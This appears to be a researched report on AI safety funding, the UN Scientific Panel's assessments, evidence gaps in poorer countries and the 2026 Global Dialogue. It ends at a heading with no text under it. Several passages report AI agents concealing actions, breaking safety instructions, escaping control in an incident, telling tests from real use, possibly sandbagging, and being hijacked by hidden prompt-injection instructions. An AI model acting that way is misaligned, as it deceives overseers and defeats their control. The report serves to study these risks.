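Conference papers are a better guide to what academics study than to what happens inside companies. Companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the UN Panel, and they can improve a model without publishing how. Conference papers also leave out some safety work, because many safety researchers publish reports and blog posts that no conference considers.

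No current count of the people working on safety appears to be public, so authorship is a rough substitute. Researchers from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of the safety papers in the online analysis, those from OpenAI on 74 and those from Anthropic on 51, but the number of papers a team publishes doesn't always reflect its size. Headcounts would also be less informative than they used to be, because AI now does some of the work. The UN Panel cites a report that developers generate 75% of their new code with AI.

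Spending is even harder to compare. The UN Panel cites a projection that major technology companies will make about $770 billion in capital investments in 2026, up from roughly $150 billion in 2023. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that investigated the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, runs on a grant of $36 million. At the projected rate, the companies would spend that much about every 25 minutes. But their investment pays for data centres that train new models, serve customers and run safety experiments, and one nonprofit's grant doesn't include AI companies' own safety spending. The figures show how little money outside scrutiny has, but they can't be used to calculate the ratio of capability research to safety research.

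Much of the funding for outside safety research also depends on the success of the companies being studied. Stan reports that the next wave of funding is on hold until AI companies go public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects some of the main donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI, and asks what would happen to safety funding if the companies lost 80% of their value. One person Chen consulted thought the money might matter less in that case, presumably because AI development would also slow.

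Computing power would be a more useful measure, because a company's capability researchers, safety researchers and customers all need it. Outsiders would have to learn from the companies how they divide it among these groups, and Resolution 79/325 gives the UN Panel no right to ask for that information.

### What the assessments concluded

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has stronger evidence that capabilities are rising quickly than that safeguards are falling further behind. It could point to measured trends in capabilities. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. One study found that the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete was doubling every four to seven months.

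There is no similar trend line for safeguards. The members list weaknesses instead. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and might then behave differently. Attackers who hid instructions in documents got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Even companies that keep full control of their models have "currently insufficient" means of preventing misuse. These weaknesses are good evidence that safeguards are inadequate, but a list from one moment can't show that the gap between capabilities and safeguards is widening.

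In the February 2026 AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues reported that reliable safety testing before release had become harder over the previous year. Models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

Both bodies describe an evidence dilemma, and the UN Panel cites the AI Safety Report on it. Bengio and colleagues write that a government that acts too early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

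A three-year study of children like the eleven-year-old who talks to a chatbot every night could provide firm evidence, but by the end she would be fourteen and the company would probably have replaced the model. If her government instead banned chatbots for all children because of a few alarming cases, it would also take away uses in education and health care that the UN Panel considers beneficial.

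The dilemma gives governments no general reason to act or to wait, so they have to judge which mistake they could more easily reverse. Little is lost by temporarily limiting a chatbot's most manipulative features if later research finds them harmless, but nobody can undo a child's death. Some early rules are also hard to reverse, especially once companies and agencies have built their systems around them.

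Evidence also comes late because companies hold so much of it, and governments could change that. The UN Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and discusses incident reports and monitoring after release. Another partial answer is for companies to decide in advance how they will respond to risks. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing risks as their models improve. Under such a framework, a company may promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability, without waiting for harm to occur. But the UN Panel points out that developers define the thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification.

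In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping the agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control today's AI agents, let alone more capable ones. The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can't dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. According to Bengio, three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

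The members thought that safeguards were advancing too slowly, and that doing more of the same safety research faster might not be enough. Current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. A safeguard designed today might fail once agents can understand it and plan around it.

A single incident can prove that a failure is possible, but not how likely it is. So the members did not predict a severe loss of human control, but they also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. They suggested that AI safety may now concern countries' collective security as well as how companies govern themselves.

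### When AI does the research

The gap could grow as AI takes over more of the research. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering. AI agents outperformed human researchers on its tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. Models have improved since those tests, so the panel treats the results as a minimum for current ability. Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and so brings the next advance sooner.

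The strength of that loop is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. They named AI that speeds up AI research as a possible cause of the acceleration.

If AI helped safety researchers as much as capability researchers, the balance between the two fields might stay the same, but some safety work is harder to check. A capability researcher can often tell from a test score whether an agent's change to a model worked, but a safety researcher who asks an agent to look for deception in another model has to trust the agent's report or repeat the work. The UN Panel also warns that a model could deliberately do worse on tests for dangerous capabilities.

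If an AI agent did poor safety research and nobody noticed, the laboratory's staff might conclude that the safety problems were harder. The UN Panel suggests assigning people to tasks that nobody can yet verify automatically. That would make the results more trustworthy, but if more safety research than capability research needed such checking, AI would speed up safety research less.

### How much safety research, and on which harms

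*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that companies reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), the author of *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. A company that moved computing power to safety research on its own could fall behind its competitors, but a rule for all companies would reduce that disadvantage.

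Gan models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. In one version of the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%. When the starting figure is 25%, it falls to 14%. The starting figures are assumptions, so these results illustrate the value of early safety work but do not estimate the real danger.

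The main objection to a quota is that companies could meet it by relabelling capability research. Ren and colleagues write that researchers already present their work as safety research to win grants, and that work by well-known safety teams counts as safety research almost by default. Gan finds that committing to a constant share in advance has little downside unless safety work also advances capability, as training on human feedback did. A quota would therefore need outside auditors to check what the research achieved.

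A second group of critics worries that safety research speeds up the release of dangerous systems. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If the companies would otherwise have held the models back, safety research brought the release forward. Defenders of safety research can reply that competition would probably have led the companies to release the models anyway, with weaker safeguards. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the safeguards. The criticism would be much weaker if companies had to prove to an outside body that their safeguards worked before releasing a model.

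The boundary between safety and capability research is blurred, but funders can test which side a particular project falls on. For truthfulness and alignment with human preferences, the safetywashing results support the doubt that anyone can separate the two well enough to fund only one. The results count against that doubt for sycophancy and resistance to jailbreaks, where more capable models did no better or did worse.

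The longest-running dispute is over whether focusing on future catastrophe draws attention away from harms people suffer now. Silva quotes two prominent scientists who consider the future danger more serious. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that other issues "cease to even matter" once everyone is extinct. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called the possibility of AI replacing humans as the dominant intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

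Silva argues that this ranking determines whose suffering counts as a safety problem. Most companies' safety frameworks have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination, though Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. In Silva's sample, safety research overtook ethics research between 2020 and 2025. 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

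These figures don't prove that one field displaced the other. The number of papers in the sample almost tripled, so ethics research could have grown, but more slowly than safety research. Silva also assigned each paper to a single category and placed discrimination and privacy under ethics, so few of the remaining safety papers were likely to discuss such harms. Silva's finding that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics is more informative, because the definitions don't explain it. Researchers can learn from these metrics how a model behaves in a test, but usually not what happened to anyone who used it.

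Crowding out is easier to see in the international assessments, which have limited space and readers with limited time. The 2025 AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks from the most advanced systems and said they aimed to complement broader assessments such as the UN Panel's. This division of labour is sensible if the UN Panel covers the rest in depth, but Tucker and colleagues found the Panel's treatment of existing harms thin.

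Hinton and Tegmark may be right that extinction would be worse than discrimination, but whether the next grant should go to preventing extinction depends on what the grant would achieve. Ten researchers might make little difference to a distant catastrophe but quickly find out why a hospital's software fails certain patients, or the reverse could be true. Some problems belong to both fields. Sycophancy, for example, already harms people in distress, and a model that tells its developers what they want to hear would be harder to supervise as it became more capable.

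AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of links between researchers stayed within one of the two fields. They warn that the same division is spreading to policy and benchmark design.

### Who sets the budgets

People affected by AI bear the risks of a poor balance between safety and capability research, but companies decide how much of their own money and computing power goes to each. Outside the companies, a few donors have great influence. In the online analysis of conference papers, 120 safety papers listed funding from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, while ten listed the next most common philanthropic funder. When the UN Panel launched its Preliminary Report, Bengio told journalists that developers could build AI that concentrated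 on honest and factual answers, though this might not be the most profitable approach, according to a UN transcript.

People outside these companies and foundations would not all want the same balance. In Gan's model, safety research can take computing power from customers or from capability research. If a company took it from customers, the patient who relies on machine translation could lose out, because her hospital might get a slower or less accurate service. A farmer who has never used AI would lose nothing and still benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe. The call-centre worker might want the company to take computing power from capability research, since a delay there could let her keep her job longer. The company has some reason to consider the hospital, which could switch to a competitor, but the farmer and the call-centre worker are not its customers.

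## Whose experience the research records

The UN Panel's members may synthesise only "existing research", a limit already in the UN's June 2025 draft. People who are not customers of an AI company can appear in its reports, but only if researchers have studied people like them. Any imbalance in the research can therefore pass into those reports.

Suppose 100 studies have tested whether AI gives patients correct instructions when they leave hospital, and 90 of them come from rich countries, where about one in six of the world's people live.

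| | Studies | Correct instructions | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 90 | 95% | One in six |
| All other countries | 10 | 70% | Five in six |

If the members gave every study equal weight, they would report that AI is right 92.5% of the time. If they weighted the studies by where people live, the figure would be about 74%. The equal-weight summary would put the error rate at 7.5% rather than about 26%, even though every study was accurate.

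Careful members would report results for rich countries and for the rest separately. They would still know less about the rest, because ten studies give a less precise average than ninety. If results typically differed by 15 percentage points from study to study, the margin of error would be about 3 points for rich countries and 9 for the rest. The members also could not correct for people nobody had studied. If all ten studies came from English-speaking hospitals in capital cities, reweighting them would not show how well the system served a patient who spoke only Dinka, a language of South Sudan.

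### Where the evidence comes from

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges in its Preliminary Report that research on AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings, and that economists have mostly studied advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. Its members warn that policies built on this research may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

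Generalising is risky even between rich countries. Among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. If American results don't predict outcomes in Denmark, they are a poor guide to how AI will affect a market trader in Lagos.

AI development is even more concentrated. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and all other countries combined had 10%. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 in all other countries.

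Researchers need computing power to test models on a large scale or adapt them to a local language, but not to interview call-centre workers, so these figures don't measure the evidence directly. Okolo and Raji add that many universities in poorer countries also lack up-to-date courses and specialist teachers, and that companies in richer countries can offer their graduates higher salaries. Some of the people best placed to study AI's effects in poorer countries therefore leave.

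The Preliminary Report ends with examples of areas where the members cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- productivity and the wider economy
- jobs
- the use of AI by non-state groups to develop chemical or biological weapons
- energy, water and other environmental costs
- the global AI supply chain
- whether governance measures work
- effects on individuals and societies

The list is organised by subject, so it doesn't show which people are missing from the research. Data workers' labelling appears only as one stage of a supply chain that needs further investigation. A funder would learn more from a list of populations, such as children who use chatbots in languages the chatbots haven't been tested in. Unlike some of the gaps in safety research, many of these could be filled with existing methods if someone paid for a survey or a test.

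### Languages with and without a government behind them

The most detailed data on who is missing are about languages. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counts the models and datasets on Hugging Face for 6,003 languages, and the UN Panel adapted this work for its map of language AI. Co-author Anna Korhonen is a member of the Panel.

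English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while languages near the bottom of the ranking gained about four. Above rank 116, a language twice as far down the ranking has a little over half as many models; below that, it has less than a third as many. Almost all the languages above rank 116 are official languages of a state or an international body.

Among languages that have at least one model, the number of speakers explains only about 30% of the variation in how many models a language has. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and ten models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria. Occhini and colleagues attribute the strong position of small European languages partly to the European Union's support.

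These counts show where developers have put their effort, but they don't measure how well the models and datasets work. All ten models for a language may be bad, or its speakers may do well with a large commercial model that isn't on Hugging Face. The researchers recognise that some models may be bad, and say that no measure could establish quality for so many languages. They also checked whether models that nominally cover hundreds of languages were distorting the counts. The inequality was greater when they counted only models and datasets that each cover a single language.

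The UN Panel's map gives each country the score of its best-served native language, which hides some of this inequality. The United States and Australia therefore appear well served, although Occhini and colleagues found that AI developers had neglected every language there except English. Australia's score doesn't show how poorly AI serves a speaker of an Aboriginal language in Queensland, much as a state delegation can leave a minority unrepresented.

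### How Tigrinya came into the report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devotes a separate box to one neglected language, Tigrinya, which between 7 and 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into Tigrinya has mistranslated smallpox as syphilis and gonorrhoea as diabetes. It has also mistranslated antibiotics as "intravenous insecticides" in text telling patients what they had received.

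Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) report these examples in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*. They used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, another Ethiopian language. Half the sentences gave general health information and half came from the notes patients receive when they leave hospital. Native speakers rated each translation for accuracy and clinical risk, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their ratings.

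The raters found 46.6% of the translated discharge sentences inadequate, compared with 38.5% of the health information. Some errors reversed an instruction, such as one to put no weight on a limb. One Amharic translation left out the name of the drug, amoxicillin, but kept the dose. The researchers tried rewording the English before translation and translating by way of Arabic. Both methods removed some errors and added others, and neither stopped "antibiotics" from becoming "insecticide" in Tigrinya.

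The percentages do not show how often Google Translate fails ordinary patients. The researchers wanted to find many kinds of error, so they included sentences whose meaning changed when translated back into English. They also took account of how many medical terms each sentence contained. All the discharge notes came from one hospital in Boston. The UN Panel sensibly quotes the examples and not the percentages, although its box does not name the system that produced them.

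The results may also be out of date. Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenWHO*, found that large language models consistently translated health texts better than older systems, including in nine languages with little digital text. But the newer models still make dangerous mistakes. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini translated a Dinka phrase about a patient's history of diabetes as "What is the name you have been given in the sugar?" So the UN Panel's advice that hospitals test such systems in the relevant language before relying on them still holds, even if Google has since corrected the word for antibiotics.

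Tigrinya speakers are in the report partly by luck. An earlier paper, *Error Analysis of Tigrinya*, found frequent mistranslations and omissions in three translation systems, but its texts were about culture, business, politics and science. The medical evidence exists because Nigatu and colleagues included native speakers and a physician who could check their work. They had enough people to study only two languages in depth. Speakers of most other languages have no such team, so the UN Panel could not write a similar box about them even if the systems served them badly.

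Even for Tigrinya, the researchers tested sentences and did not follow patients, so their study does not show how many people have received such instructions or what those people did next.

### Systems that few outsiders have checked

Auditors can learn more about real users because they examine systems already in use. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted published audits and assessments by outsiders of systems deployed in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty from the past decade, although other researchers had documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit for sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

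They combine this count with lessons from their own organisation, Eticas, whose work includes three audits and 13 lighter assessments. They report four recurring problems, all of which appeared in one of the audits, of a system that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country.

First, the system's users misunderstood what it predicted. Officials described the score as a child's risk of having her rights violated, but it estimated how likely she was to enter a programme that separates children from their families. The developers chose that outcome because it was the easiest to predict. A child in great danger could still get a low score if the authorities had never noticed her.

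Second, the headline measure of accuracy was misleading. The developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well the system ranked children by risk, but at the alert threshold it detected only 73% of the children who were later separated. About 3 children in 1,000 are separated, and the system issues alerts for the top 5% of scores. Among 100,000 children, it would therefore flag 5,000, including 219 of the 300 who would be separated. More than 95% of the alerts would be for children who stayed with their families.

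Third, the system scored children aged 16 and 17, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data. Fourth, it gave Indigenous children higher risk scores on average, even though the developers had removed Indigenous status from the data. The scores were presumably higher because other variables, such as income, were correlated with Indigenous status.

Eticas delivered the audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it, so for six years no scientific assessment could cite its evidence. By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank published Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating. According to that audit, the system tends to underestimate the risk to women aged 18 to 39.

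Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that no institution created in the recent wave of AI governance is responsible for checking systems already in use in these regions. They say that the new AI safety institutes focus on the most advanced models and have no mandate to monitor what happens after release. Only two of the 11 members of the institutes' international network, Kenya and Singapore, are from these regions.

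These findings call for caution because Eticas sells audits and the authors want funders to require them. Much of their evidence comes from their own work, and readers cannot check the unpublished part. They also wrongly attribute the AI Safety Report to the network of safety institutes. The number of audits they count depends on the definition used, and falls to between ten and fifteen under the strictest one. But even if they had missed as many audits as they found, the total would be under 40 for several continents, compared with 234 known systems in one region's public sector.

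Their main claim also applies to the bodies in this field. The UN Panel and the AI Safety Report can summarise audits but cannot order them. National authorities sometimes can. In 2022, court-ordered examinations in Buenos Aires showed that the city had used a face-recognition system meant for finding fugitives to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. That evidence exists because civil society organisations brought a case and a judge could compel the city to cooperate.

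### Whether the definition of AI leaves people out

Readers of an audit usually learn who built, bought or ran the system. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the UN Panel's definition of AI hides those people. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", but its members dropped the phrase in 2023. The European Union's AI Act still describes a system as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN Panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning designers or objectives. Salvaggio expects governments to rely on the Panel's report, and fears that their policies will also overlook the people behind AI systems.

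The best reply is that a definition only has to tell readers what counts as AI, just as a definition of a bridge can leave out engineers without excusing them if the bridge collapses. Elsewhere, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addresses responsibility explicitly, saying that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio himself quotes the Panel's statement that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment.

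That reply answers the charge that the report erases human responsibility, but some of the report's wording still supports him. In the passage on sycophancy, the members write that chatbots "have developed" flattery "to prolong interactions", as though the chatbots wanted longer conversations, when companies chose how to train them and when to release them.

The definition also refers to "experience represented by data". The members explain that this includes texts and images made by people, but they do not mention that data workers label examples and rank answers. Adding a sentence on who makes the data and who builds and deploys the systems would meet most of Salvaggio's objection and also acknowledge these workers.

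### What other evidence would add

The UN Panel could use more kinds of evidence without lowering its standards, as long as its members claimed no more than each kind can support. Researchers need a representative sample to say how often an error happens, and they usually need a comparison to say what harm it causes.

**Commissioned studies** would fill gaps with the least loss of rigour, because researchers could choose samples that include people whom others had left out. The members have no budget for such studies, but a government or foundation could pay for them, and once published they would count as existing research. *TICO-19* (2020) describes a medical translation test set that public and private organisations produced together early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which covered languages with very little data.

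The drawback is that whoever pays can choose the question and withhold the findings, as happened with the child-welfare audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend committing to publication in the contract, before anyone knows the results. They cite large, publicly funded heart trials, where the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% to 8% after researchers had to register their trials in advance. Other changes in medicine may have contributed, but the drop suggests how much selective reporting can distort a field.

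**Incident reports** arrive faster and can reveal harms that no researcher thought to study. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents, and the European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. But incident counts are not rates, so ten reports from Kenya and 100 from the United States could reflect differences in danger, in the number of users or in how easily people can report. A patient who takes the wrong dose may never learn that a translation system caused the mistake. The members could use such reports to decide what to investigate, but not to rank countries by risk.

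Testimony can explain what happened and why it mattered to the person affected. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already uses some. In its box on sycophancy, the Panel recounts what an American mother told the US Congress about her 14-year-old son, who died after long conversations with a chatbot. The members could cite her because a legislature had invited her to speak and kept a record. A mother whose parliament holds no such hearings may have an equally strong case but no testimony on record for the members to cite.

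A witness can be wrong about causes, and whoever invites her may have chosen an unusual case. Chat logs and other written records can confirm part of her account. If the members took testimony themselves, they would need rules for checking it, for protecting witnesses such as the dissident, and for handling Indigenous knowledge, which its holders may not want to publish.

**Grey literature**, work published outside journals and academic books, would bring in material from charities, unions, government offices and universities. The Indian group LibTech analysed tens of millions of wage payments under a rural employment scheme and compared delays by caste. A doctoral thesis at Geneva, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Low-Resource Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), covers medical translation in 13 language combinations, some involving Tigrinya.

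Much of this work has not been independently reviewed, and some of it comes from organisations with a cause or a product to promote. The UN Panel already cites company papers and news reports, so these are not reasons to exclude the work altogether. The fair approach is to ask the same questions about a union's survey as about OpenAI's safety framework, such as who paid for it, how the data was collected and whether anyone else can check it.

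**Research in other languages** can be just as rigorous. An Argentine journal article in Spanish reported that developers had contaminated the training data of a system that predicted teenage pregnancy in the province of Salta. Anyone who can read Spanish can scrutinize its findings as closely as those of an English article. The members could share the reading among themselves or pay translators. If they used machine translation, they would have to check the passages they relied on, for the reasons given in their own Tigrinya box. Many small languages may have little written research to translate, so new studies would help more there.

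Readers also need translations in order to correct the UN Panel's mistakes. The website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the executive summary in the UN's six official languages but lists the full report only in English and French. An Eritrean nurse who reads Tigrinya and Arabic could therefore read the summary but not the full report's box about the language her patients speak.

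## Who is heard at the global dialogues and summits

The Eritrean nurse could have tried to raise the mistranslations in Geneva, where governments discussed the Preliminary Report at the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. She would have needed an organisation to send her, because the UN did not admit people who represented only themselves.

### Getting into the hall

The United Nations (2026) invited stakeholders in a letter that both co-chairs signed on 20 May, which left about five weeks to register. On the registration page, it asked everyone for a copy of their passport or national identity card. Charities, universities and companies also had to supply a nomination letter on official letterhead, signed by the head of the organisation or department. The organisers reviewed every request.

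A company with a public affairs office can easily produce such a letter, but a data worker would need a union or charity willing to nominate her. The organisers would learn from her letter who had sent her, but not whether other workers wanted her to speak for them. The dissident would have to give the UN a copy of her passport and then sit in the same hall as officials of the government that monitors her.

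The organisers could not admit everyone, but people who stayed at home had some alternatives. The UN planned to stream the meeting online, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. People could also send written submissions without belonging to an organisation, and the UN received 1,532 from organisations and individuals. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, according to Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation Digital Futures Lab. But submissions closed on 30 April, two months before the UN Panel published its findings, so the nurse could have described the translation problem in general but could not have used this channel to respond to what the Panel wrote about it.

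Travel was another barrier. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had warned that holding the meetings in Geneva and New York could create financial, travel and visa problems for some participants. The UN arranged support for selected people from developing countries, with money or in-kind help from the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. It published the contributors' names, as the resolution requires, but its list doesn't show how many people the contributions helped.

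### Who could speak

On the first day, the United Nations scheduled two hours for a governmental plenary and one hour for a multistakeholder plenary. At three minutes each, 40 governments could have spoken in the first and 20 speakers in the second. More than 1,000 stakeholder organisations attended, so at that rate at most about one in 50 could have spoken in the multistakeholder plenary. Governments had another plenary on the second day. The "Dialogue of Dialogues", a 90-minute moderated exchange between governments and stakeholders, followed it, according to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

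Stakeholders had more opportunities in the thematic discussions. The organisers grouped the resolution's seven themes into four clusters:

- the opportunities and wider implications of AI
- gaps in countries' access to AI and capacity to use it
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the compatibility of different approaches to governance
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

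A government and a stakeholder co-chaired each cluster. The United Nations wanted applicants for the stakeholder posts to be at the level of "senior representative or equivalent", which would rule out most data workers even if a union backed them. The role also gives its holder some authority afterwards. Rebecca Finlay, who helped to lead the safety discussion, mentioned that role in the title of an article for *Fortune*, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), which set out what she thought should happen next.

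In the first cluster, invited speakers opened the discussion. Governments and stakeholders who had signed up in advance then spoke, and the organisers hoped their remarks would produce ideas for the co-chairs' summary, according to the United Nations transcript. The co-chairs, Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, wrote the summary afterwards. Two clusters could run at the same time, so an organisation with one delegate had to miss part of the discussion.

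### Why the attendance figures differ

On the opening day, journalists heard that there were more than 4,000 participants and 1,800 organisations, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN's later account reports over 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries.

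None of these accounts includes a counting method, but the figures probably measure different things. Second-day attendance was not yet known on the opening day, so the figures given then may count registrants, some of whom never came. The count of 163 covers only countries whose governments sent a delegation. A total of more than 170 could also include countries from which only a researcher or a company employee came.

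Notes of a meeting on 8 July, in Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, record Tammsaar giving a third figure of 2,200 participants, along with 1,800 organisations. The number of organisations matches the opening-day figure, so 2,200 may be a slip for 4,200.

Even an exact total would not show how many participants were women, Indigenous people or trade unionists, or how many of them spoke.

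### What five civil society coalitions reported

Five coalitions of civil society groups published a joint assessment three weeks after the meeting. MAP-AI, which promotes wider participation in AI governance, wrote it with the Global South Alliance, the Global Digital Justice Forum, the Global Digital Rights Coalition and civil society groups from the Gender in Digital Coalition. The *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) from Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group that belongs to several of these coalitions, is dated 27 July, six weeks before the co-chairs released their summary.

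The coalitions praised the co-chairs and called the meeting an important start. But the *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), in the version on the Global Network Initiative's website, describes several groups, including women and Indigenous peoples, as "insufficiently represented". The coalitions also found that discussion of human rights varied between clusters and that stakeholders had few opportunities to engage directly with governments.

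They give no figures for this, and organisations that want more speaking time have a reason to find the existing amount too small. But López largely confirmed the complaint about missing groups at the 8 July meeting, where she acknowledged that Indigenous peoples, women's groups and environmental groups had been absent, partly because of language barriers. She urged stakeholders to organise deliberately to bring them in next time, which leaves much of the work to organisations with less money than the UN's member states.

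The coalitions made nine recommendations about procedure:

1. The next co-chairs should attend the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to many kinds of participants, and consult people there.
2. The co-chairs and secretariat should stress the need to fund the UN human rights office and related bodies properly.
3. The secretariat should help participants, especially those from developing countries, to obtain visas.
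4. Online and regional consultations should continue.
5. The Global Dialogue should have stronger links with the AI summits.
6. Civil society organisations should get a fair share of the plenary speaking roles reserved for developing countries, with special attention to groups that represent marginalised people.
7. The secretariat should confirm every speaker's place and make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead.
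8. Co-chairs should encourage balanced participation and explain their role more clearly.
9. People who can't attend, or who attend but can't speak, should have a meaningful way to contribute.

Most of these would take few resources. The seventh requires little more than competent administration, and suggests that some speakers learned very late of their place or of a change to their panel. The third is harder than it looks, because the UN can support a visa application but the host country decides it. The sixth may meet the most resistance, because giving time to an Indigenous organisation means giving others less or making the meeting longer.

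At the 8 July meeting, some civil society organisations said they had had no chance to engage, and described certain consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". The meeting was part of a larger event that civil society groups had organised as an opportunity to talk to officials. The Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* lists 180 attendees at that event, of whom 70 came from civil society and only 19 from governments.

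### Praise, and doubts about what dialogue can do

Other participants were more satisfied. The EU's diplomats called the meeting a milestone. A contributor to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* found "a clear consensus" that AI governance must be global, inclusive and grounded in human dignity.

That consensus is hard to find in the statements governments submitted. Three legal scholars read them for *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. They found that the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Türkiye and Japan didn't refer to human rights either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their positions on international human rights law. The omissions suggest that rights were a lower priority for many delegations than for the coalitions,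 though a government can support rights without mentioning them in a short speech.

The legal scholars think access to AI technology and the capacity to govern it are the most promising subject for actual commitments. Aneja and Gupta are wary of that emphasis. They argue that participants in UN discussions often assume more access to AI is good, when governments should first ask who profits from it and whether it works. Both positions have some merit, since a hospital with no translation system may benefit from an imperfect one, but only if someone there can check its output.

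Aneja and Gupta also find much to praise. The co-chairs came from two small countries, and the organisers asked participants how the meeting should work and whether it added anything to existing forums. Complaints that had long circulated mainly among campaigners and critical academics, such as those about the power of a few companies, reached a high-level meeting of governments. But participants rarely identified who was responsible for particular harms. Military AI was largely missing because the resolution excludes military uses. Domestic surveillance, the subject that matters most to the dissident, was also largely missing, although the resolution doesn't exclude it.

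The United States was absent or at most on the margins, which Aneja and Gupta consider a serious weakness because smaller countries often follow American policy. They add that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms, so the main task is to act on that evidence. Some harms are well documented in general, but there is less evidence about particular systems in particular places, as the small number of published audits from Africa, Asia and Latin America shows.

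They still want better participation as well as action. They propose formal ways for evidence from affected communities to shape the Global Dialogue's priorities, and permanent regional meetings with their own resources. Regional meetings could help with the language barriers López described, and fewer people would have to travel to Geneva or New York.

### Testing the summary against the coalitions' demands

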